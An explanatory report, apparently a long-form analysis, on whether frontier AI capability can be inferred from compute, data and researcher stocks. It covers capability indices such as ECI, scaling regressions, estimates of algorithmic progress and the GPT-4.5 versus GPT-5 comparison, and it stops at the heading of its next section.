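# Measuring frontier AI capability from compute, data and researcher stocks

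## What is being measured, and from what

The capability of an AI system is what it can do when someone uses it well. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from tests. They can also try to estimate it from the developer's stocks of computing power, training data and researchers. Because chips are large purchases, outsiders can often count them before there is a model to test. If those counts predicted capability well enough, researchers could estimate it without waiting for the model.

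Most interest is in the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. The public frontier includes only released models, and its leader changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led on one widely used scale for about a year, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

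### Stocks, flows and three meanings of "compute"

A stock is an amount held at a date, such as the chips a company owns or the researchers it employs. A flow is an amount used over a period, such as the computation used in one training run. The two can grow at quite different speeds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, estimated the capacity of all the AI chips sold up to the middle of 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the whole stock could handle 4.6 times as much agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out in many steps) as a year earlier, while the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year before.

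Measured growth in compute also depends on the unit, so a claim that a country's compute has tripled can't be interpreted without knowing which unit was used. The same stock of chips grew only 2.6 times when counted in peak 8-bit operations. Epoch's agentic measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, and by that measure one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight H200s. When Epoch checked the estimate against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput.

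There is a worse ambiguity in the word "compute" itself, which people use for three separate quantities:

- The compute stock is all the AI chips that a company or country owns or can use. Analysts often count it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip.
- Research compute is a flow: everything a developer spends on making models over a period, including small experiments, runs that fail, and the final run.
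- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training one model.

Suppose a company holds 100,000 chips, which supply 36.5 million chip-days a year. It trains its best model on 20,000 of them for 90 days, using 1.8 million chip-days, or about 5% of the annual supply. If research as a whole takes 40% of the supply, the run is about an eighth of research compute, and the other 60% of the supply goes to serving customers or sits idle. A rival with half as many chips could match the run by using about 10% of its own annual supply. The chip count therefore sets only a loose limit on the size of the training run, which depends mostly on how much compute the company privately chooses to use for it.

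*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 report on how coding agents have changed work inside the company, divides AI research into inputs, the process by which researchers turn those inputs into model capabilities, and outputs, meaning improvements in those capabilities. Chips, data and staff are inputs, and test scores measure outputs. Outsiders see least of the process, and anyone who measures capability from inputs has to assume something about it, usually that it works about equally well everywhere. This is true whether they use a single input or a composite index, which is one number made by rescaling, weighting and combining several inputs.

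OpenAI's list of inputs includes coding agents, which the usual trio of compute, data and researchers leaves out. The company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Both questions were hypothetical, but a count of staff alone would still miss an input that researchers value highly.

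### How a score is made

AI capability is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark can only distinguish models within a limited range of capability, because weaker models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and stronger models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. No single benchmark therefore covers the range from GPT-4 to the models of 2026, and developers may never run newer models on older benchmarks.

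Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to stitch the tests together. (Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.) They borrow the idea from item response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, *D*, and another for its slope, α. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

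$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score changes steeply around that point and flattens near 0% and 100%. The slope, α, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

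Here is a small invented case, with two models and two tests. Model B never took the easy test.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 12% |
| Model B | no score | 73% |

For now, this example assumes that both slopes are 1 and sets the easy test's difficulty to 0, since only differences matter. Model A's 88% on the easy test corresponds to σ(2), so its capability is 2. Its 12% on the hard test corresponds to σ(−2), so the hard test is 2 units above model A, at 4. Model B's 73% on the hard test corresponds to σ(1), so B is 1 unit above that test, at 5. This puts the two models 3 units apart on the same scale. The formula also gives a testable prediction that B should score σ(5), or just over 99%, on the easy test.

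These estimates depend on model A, the only model that took both tests, and on the assumption about slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, the same three scores would put its difficulty at 6 and model B at 8, doubling the gap between the models. Determining which slope is right would require scores from a third model on both tests, which is why the method needs many models with overlapping results.

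Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with three or fewer scores. They used least squares to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

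The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method, with regularly updated data and a scale that is easier to read. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and these two values fix the scale for all other models. According to Epoch AI's account of its work in 2025, each model again needs at least four benchmark scores.

The real data have the same gaps as the invented table. Epoch illustrates the index with three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), a mock version of the AIME competition, and FrontierMath, which is much harder than either. GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5, in its medium setting, scores 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. The only test they share is FrontierMath, and the curve is so flat near GPT-4's score that the difference between 1% and 2% shifts the estimate as much as the difference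 between 50% and 67% would. The comparison therefore depends on other models with middling results. The problem is worst at the top of the range. Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have yet done well on them.

A score of 150 has no meaning on its own, so the Rosetta Stone paper ties its capability scale to a more concrete measure, the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long people take to complete a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time (or, for a stricter version, 80% of the time). Capability on the Rosetta Stone scale tracked the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For GPT-5, the paper's formula gives a time horizon of about three hours. This matches the METR figure reported in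 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), but it isn't an independent test because the formula was derived using METR's data.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that training improved by only 6 points a year. The best score was 136.6 in September 2024, from o1-mini, and 162.5 in June 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In an earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024 instead and estimated it at 90%.

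OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows a faster rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This does not establish a further acceleration, because the figure covers a different period and OpenAI cautions that its models do better on its own version of the index than on Epoch's.

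The trend is more certain than any single ranking. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the central estimates of several rivals. Scores also change as new results come in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the edition with data to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 is ahead by a quarter of a point in the later one.

### What the score leaves out

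Ho and colleagues describe each model's capability with a single number. They knew this was a false simplification, but wanted to see whether the simplest version would give sensible results, and it mostly does. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions fit the actual results with an average R² of 0.81. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several of them fall short on GeoBench, which involves images and where Google's Gemini models do better than predicted. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies are training for different things. For an input measure, this means two developers could spend the same amount and get different scores because the benchmarks happen to favour one of them.

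A score also depends on how much computation the model may use while answering. Epoch's tables list Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, with the same training but different reasoning limits. It scored 36% on the mock AIME and 138.1 on the ECI with no reasoning allowance, and 78% and 142.5 when allowed 32,000 tokens of reasoning (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The ECI difference equals nearly four months of frontier progress at the current rate.

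Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, generalises the point. A result is specific to a model, benchmark version, prompting method, computing budget, marking method and date, and changing any of them can change the number. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from the public record, but found it inadequate for that purpose and audited it instead. The audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026. Its main finding is that only seven of them had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Both figures are needed for the same model to learn how capability depends on training compute.

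The gaps here also follow a pattern. All 35 open-weight systems (those whose makers publish the trained model for anyone to run) had a compute estimate, and none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon and 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. The METR series also has a break between the old and new versions of its test. For seven models measured on both, a lead of one doubling on the old version became about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so splicing the two together gives the wrong growth rate. The same METR programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%), and because these come from one set of tasks, they do not amount to 52 independent confirmations.

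This is a single-author preprint with a hand-picked sample, and its choice of measure makes the overlap look especially small. Epoch gives ECI scores to many open-weight models, so pairing training compute with the ECI would yield far more than seven cases. That still wouldn't cover the closed models of 2026, which include those at the frontier, because they lack the compute figure.

Ramez Naam argues, more basically, that benchmark results are a poor guide to real work. His November 2026 essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents succeed at tasks inside those companies. From these he estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, agents can complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests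 and for faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR time horizons gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times Naam's figures.

Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are the times of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to a factor of about three or four. The tasks themselves probably account for some of the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can mark them, they involve no other agents, few require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes.

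In OpenAI's November figures, success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. His rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year should mean nearly three doublings a year. From June to October, OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly than that. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers a few months at one company, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as the agents improved. If researchers gave better agents harder tasks, the success rate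 would understate the improvement.

Even if Naam is right, testing whether inputs predict capability requires a common scale to show whether a model with ten times the training compute does better, and by how much. In-house success rates can't provide one, because Google's engineers and OpenAI's researchers set different tasks to different models, and most developers publish no such figures. Even within mathematics, tests differ so much in difficulty and marking that Epoch AI has to put the models on a shared scale before it can describe trends. If benchmarks overstate real ability by a similar factor for every model, they still rank the models in the right order. But if the gap between benchmark scores and real ability is growing, 14 points a year can't be read as a rate of improvement in useful work.

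Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as a common scale, an alternative to the ECI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before, and lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives its logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test set. But perplexity captures only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it also varies with how each developer splits text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 27 points apart on the ECI but, he observes, close together on OpenAI's graph. Almost all of OpenAI's gains in those years came from later training and from reasoning, which perplexity does not measure.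 The ECI is therefore better for comparing finished models, and it is the performance measure that best fits most of the evidence on compute.

### The argument for input measures

The case for judging capability by what developers hold has four premises.

1. A model's score rises predictably with what goes into its training.
2. Larger stocks lead to larger inputs in the holder's best model.
3. Holders do not draw much on one another's models.
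4. Released models show what their makers have.

Inferring that country X has better AI than country Y because it has five times the chips requires two assumptions. The first is that the extra chips go into X's best model. The invented company above shows why this is not automatic: a developer can spread a large stock over many projects and customers, while a smaller rival concentrates its chips. The second is that extra compute raises the model's score by a reasonably steady amount. Otherwise, even knowing the exact size of the training run would not be enough to tell how good the model is.

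Estimating country Y's capability from its stocks also assumes that Y works mainly from its own resources, which may not be true. Developers can train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (distillation), or build on a model whose weights someone else has published. If that other model was trained in country X, some of X's chips would be contributing to Y's scores, and Y's models would score higher than its own stock would suggest.

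The premise about release is needed to check the others, because outsiders can score only the models they can access. Every comparison of stocks with performance therefore uses a developer's released models as a proxy for everything it has. If a company keeps a stronger model to itself for some months, the public record understates what its inputs produced. If every developer held its models back for the same six months, all the estimates of capability level would be out of date, but the ranking of developers would still be correct. If only the leader held back, the ranking could be wrong too, and no one could tell from the public scores.

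## Training compute and a model's score

Training compute has the best records of the three inputs, so it offers the fairest test of whether a model's score rises predictably with what goes into its training. The relationship is closest among models that differ in little else. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied model families, meaning models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They reduced each model's benchmark results to a single general score. Within each family, that score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9, so each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by about the same amount.

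Training compute and score are less closely related across models from different developers and years, which are the models outsiders usually want to compare. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores on two hard tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. Many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, are missing because Epoch had no compute estimate for them.

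### Separating compute from date and developer

A plot of score against compute can't show how much of the rise compute caused, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Their performance measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted this equation:

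$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} c + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the score and *c* is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which undoes the S-shaped curve σ so that a straight line can fit scores that can't pass 100%. The term δ captures what all models of a period have in common, such as published improvements in method. The term ν, the "secret sauce" of the title, is how much better or worse a developer consistently does than its compute and dates suggest. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

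The estimated slope, β, is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would raise a model's score from 30% to 49%, from 50% to 69%, or from 85% to 93%.

The slope also gives a way to express better methods as extra compute. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) have log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) with the same compute and type of developer. To find how much extra compute would have produced the same gain, set the two equal:

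$$\beta\log_{10}(Mc) = \beta\log_{10}c + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 10^{\delta/\beta} = 10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor like M. On this estimate, $10^{24}$ FLOP in late 2024 could train a model as capable as $7.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP could in early 2023.

The factor of 7.5 is very uncertain. The slope has a standard error of 0.192, which gives a 95% range of about 0.41 to 1.17. Slopes in that range give factors from 4 to 47 if the period effect is unchanged. The middle period has an effect of 0.702, slightly more than the last one, so all the shared progress in this dataset falls before mid-2024. Methods probably kept improving after that, but a change in the kinds of models that people submitted to the leaderboard could produce this pattern.

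The formula also applies to developers. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. OpenAI's coefficient implies a factor of about 10, but its standard error is almost as large as the coefficient, so the data are also consistent with no advantage. Mertens and colleagues include "teacher models" among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. When a developer distills from a teacher model, some of the apparent efficiency comes from the teacher's compute, which the developer's FLOP count leaves out.

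Compute efficiency varies just as widely among models from the same company. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

### How compute can explain both 32% and 88%

In the study, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. But it accounts for 77% of the score of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the best model in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

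The 32% is a share of the variance in models' scores. The regression has an R² of 0.53, so compute, period and developer together explain about half of that variance. Mertens and colleagues divided up that half with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the variables in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the R². Compute accounts for 32% of the total variance, period and developer together account for 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

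Training compute could not have explained all the variation in scores, because many of the 809 models are fine-tunes, existing models that someone has trained a little further. In the study's data, 770 leaderboard entries come from 211 base models. A fine-tune with no token count of its own takes its base model's, so two fine-tunes of the same base can have the same compute and very different scores. Among 122 models from major developers, the share of variation that compute explains rises to 45%.

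The 88% is the share of GPT-4.5's score that comes from compute. The paper's abstract incorrectly words it as a statement about differences between models. Mertens and colleagues add up the terms of the equation for GPT-4.5 and calculate the fraction that comes from compute, which depends on the compute level they start from. A starting point of about $10^{18}$ FLOP, enough to train only a tiny model, reproduces both published figures. Starting from $10^{21}$ FLOP would instead give 62% for Llama 2 70B and 84% for GPT-4.5.

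The change from one top model to the next is safer to use because it doesn't depend on a starting point. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the difference between the two developers +0.3, and the individual models' own effects −1.3. On this accounting, compute alone contributed more than the total gain. The negative model effect means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

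This is consistent with the 32%. In the study's data, GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which outweighs any difference in efficiency. Two models picked at random from the leaderboard are usually much closer in compute, so fine-tuning and other choices matter more.

The scatter between models gives a rough idea of how wrong a prediction would be for a new model, which neither figure measures. A 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to about 1.3 in log-odds. If a model's compute, date and developer predict a score of 50%, and the scatter is symmetrical, the middle 80% of such models would score between about 35% and 65%. A real forecast would be less accurate, because the forecaster would have to guess the period effect for a period that had only just begun.

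### Does the result hold at the frontier?

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses while answering. When they added these models back, the variance shares stayed the same and frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The omission matters more now than in the period they studied, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model.

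The slope also seems to flatten for larger models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, they got a slope of 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. From a starting score of 50%, ten times the compute would raise a smaller model's score to 75% but a larger model's only to 61%. With the flatter slope, the extra compute behind GPT-4.5 would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 gain in log-odds, about two-thirds, instead of more than all of it.

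Some of this flattening may come from inaccurate compute figures. OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4.5, so the study uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.AI of $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, or about $4\times10^{27}$. If estimates like this are too high, the largest models will seem to score low for their compute.

This estimate does look too high. It is about eight times Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model up to September 2025, about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. According to *How to update if pre-training is dead*, GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-R1-0528, which implies $3\times10^{26}$ to $6\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts a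 hundredfold increase over GPT-4 at $10^{27}$ FLOP, so a tenfold increase would be about $10^{26}$ FLOP.

If GPT-4.5 used $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, about 630 times as much as Llama 2 70B, and the regression coefficients stay the same, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still most of the gain. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the contribution would be 1.7.

The lower figure of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP also moves GPT-4.5 from below to slightly above the score that the published regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its compute and date. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, reached a similar result from Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of each other and so probably used similar methods. If a trend fitted to those eight models is extended to ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, GPT-4.5 matches or beats the predicted performance.

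Because the LifeArchitect.AI figures are uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on them. The best model in the last period is then DeepSeek V3, with $10^{25.8}$ FLOP and a score of 73.2%. They report that compute contributed +1.5 to the gain since Llama 2 70B, more than any other factor. However, their table for this check has an error. The four contributions add up to 1.2, the printed total is 2.5 (the same as for GPT-4.5), and the two models' scores imply a gain of 1.8. Compute is still the largest contribution, but the table is too inconsistent to give its precise share.

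### The best score for a given budget

A regression on all models describes typical results, and many models on a public leaderboard are hobby projects or failed experiments. The score a good team can get from a given amount of compute may be more useful for judging a serious developer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by finding, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that 98% of models do not exceed.

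The analysis doesn't use the very best score because a curve drawn through the maximum scores would follow outliers such as Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. That model scores 83% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scores 36%. Something other than compute or a generally useful method probably explains the gap.

The curve has the familiar S shape, with a floor $y_0$ and a ceiling $y_0 + L$:

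$$q(c) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + b\log_{10} c)$$

The fitting procedure penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above one, so only about 2% of models end up above the curve. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to open-weight models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two points is a large error here, because only 2% of models were supposed to beat the curve, so it means that either none did or twice as many did as expected. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.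 On a measure that also counts how far scores are from the curve, knowing the compute reduced the error on later models by about a fifth.

The test also covered only levels of compute that already appeared in the earlier period, so it shows only that the relationship lasted for a few months among existing model sizes. Estimating the next frontier model requires extending the curve to a training run larger than any before it, which the study did not test.

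Mathematics was the big exception over time. In a separate fit based on model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains came from training small models on more text, which also uses more compute, so they weren't all due to better methods.

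A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the two fits can be compared at that level. For MMLU-Pro they are close, with the compute curve giving 56% and the size-based fit 52%. For mathematics the compute curve gives 54% and the size-based fit 94%, so the compute curve had become badly out of date.

Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference when they switched from MMLU-Pro to MATH Level 5. Their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5 times to 11 times, and the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41 times to 186 times. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that training after pretraining raises mathematics and instruction-following scores a lot but MMLU-Pro scores only a little. Training compute is therefore a better guide to how much a model knows than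 to how well it performs skills that developers can train for directly.

Zhang and colleagues summarised results across benchmarks with three factors, which accounted for about 95% of the variation. Only the main factor rose clearly with compute, which may be one reason why general indices track compute better than single tests do.

### How fast methods improve

To compare a chip count or FLOP figure from 2026 with one from 2023, analysts must adjust for better methods. They usually do this using the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the factor by which the compute needed to reach the same performance falls each year. Published estimates of this factor range from about 3 to 60.

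A 2024 study led by Anson Ho, who later led the Rosetta Stone paper, is at the low end, with a factor of about 3 a year. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining. Mertens and colleagues' factor of 7.5 works out to about 3.5 a year, because the midpoints of their first and last periods are about 20 months apart.

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues start from their capability score, *C*, and training compute, *F*:

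$$C = k\ln F + b$$

The slope *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Llama models, because models in the same family share a recipe and so have roughly the same *b*. The average across the families is 0.168. Using this value of *k* to calculate *b* for each frontier model gives estimates of *b* that rise by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

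As in the MMLU-Pro regression, the answer comes from dividing a gain by a slope and using the result as an exponent, so a small change in the slope can change the answer a lot. The Llama 2 models' slope of 0.20 gives a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models' slope of 0.12 gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. In the MMLU-Pro data, the larger half of the major developers' models have a slope of 0.467 and a period effect of 0.799, which raises the factor from the original 7.5 to 51.

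Other estimates are based on the least training compute that any model has used to reach a fixed score, and how quickly that minimum falls, instead of on a slope. For models from 2023 to 2025, scored on the Intelligence Index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the minimum falls by a factor of 16 a year using the median across score levels, or about 60 using a weighted average.

| Method | Fall in compute needed, per year |
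|---|---|
| Pretraining only, models of 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| MMLU-Pro period effects, Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | about 3.5x |
| Capability scale with the slope from all models, Ho and colleagues | 2.7x to 3.5x |
| Capability scale with the slope from Llama families, Ho and colleagues | about 6x (range 1x to 50x) |
| Least compute in each capability band, Ho and colleagues | median about 10x (range 2x to 400x) |
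| Capability scale with compute and date fitted together, Ho and colleagues | about 20x (95% interval 7x to 40x) |
| Least compute at each Artificial Analysis score | 16x or about 60x |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The estimate of 3 covers pretraining only, while 16 and 60 include gains from later training and from reasoning. The two higher estimates also include distilled models, without counting the compute used to train the models they learned from. And they compare later models with the first model to reach a given score, which may have used more compute than it needed. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a monthly rate of progress would give a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, a year.

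A catch-up rate is the right rate for estimating when a smaller developer could match last year's best model, but not how fast the frontier would advance if compute stopped growing.

There may be no single correct rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains in its reconstruction (on a log scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other was a better division of compute between model size and training data. The figure depends on extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, developers with little compute gain much less from the same published methods than those with a lot. Multiplying every developer's compute by the same annual factor would overrate the smaller ones.

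Predicted scores are somewhat less uncertain than the table suggests, because a prediction uses *k* and *b* directly. Calculating the compute saving means dividing one by the other and taking the exponential, which magnifies the errors in both. Across the three Llama-based estimates, the annual gain from better methods at fixed compute ranges only from 0.26 to 0.40 capability units, while the implied compute saving ranges from 4 to 20 times. The central estimates are roughly 7 ECI points a year from better methods and 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

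Judging by these numbers, training compute seems to have played a much smaller role in recent frontier progress than the 88% implies. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, is 0.91 units above GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale, and tripling the compute would add only 0.18. So extra training compute explains at most about a fifth of the improvement. Two years of better methods at the central rate would add another 0.6, which leaves a fairly small remainder.

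Mertens and colleagues got a different answer mainly because they excluded reasoning models, so their last frontier model was GPT-4.5, which had an unusually large training run. The largest runs also did not reliably produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that compute in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, but some of those models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their best rivals.

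### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are the clearest case where training compute would have predicted the wrong winner. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored higher than GPT-4.5, released that February, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. Before that, each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The exact ratio between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is unknown. Epoch AI puts the training cost of GPT-4.5 slightly below that of Grok 4, so if GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, its run may have been several times smaller than GPT-4.5's.

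GPT-5 was nevertheless much better. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the difference of 0.56 is about a year's progress at the frontier. With their slope of 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to get that gain from scale alone. The methods improved by at least that factor in six months, which is more than most of the table's estimates for a full year, so a forecast that assumed a smooth annual rate of algorithmic progress would not have predicted the jump.

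The improvement came largely from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Epoch AI explains that developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. With the new techniques, a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

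OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to do so, and that competition from other companies discouraged it from waiting. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

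Training compute still matters. Large percentage increases in post-training took little compute only because post-training started out so small. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon take up a large part of the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Outsiders will struggle to check this, since Costa's audit had no compute estimate for any closed system from 2026.

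GPT-5 also looks less like an exception if one counts more than the final training run. OpenAI may have used a larger model to generate some of the training data for a smaller one, in which case it isn't obvious which model's total should include that compute. Epoch AI estimates, from projections of OpenAI's spending, that the company's compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

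## The compute a company or country holds and the models it produces

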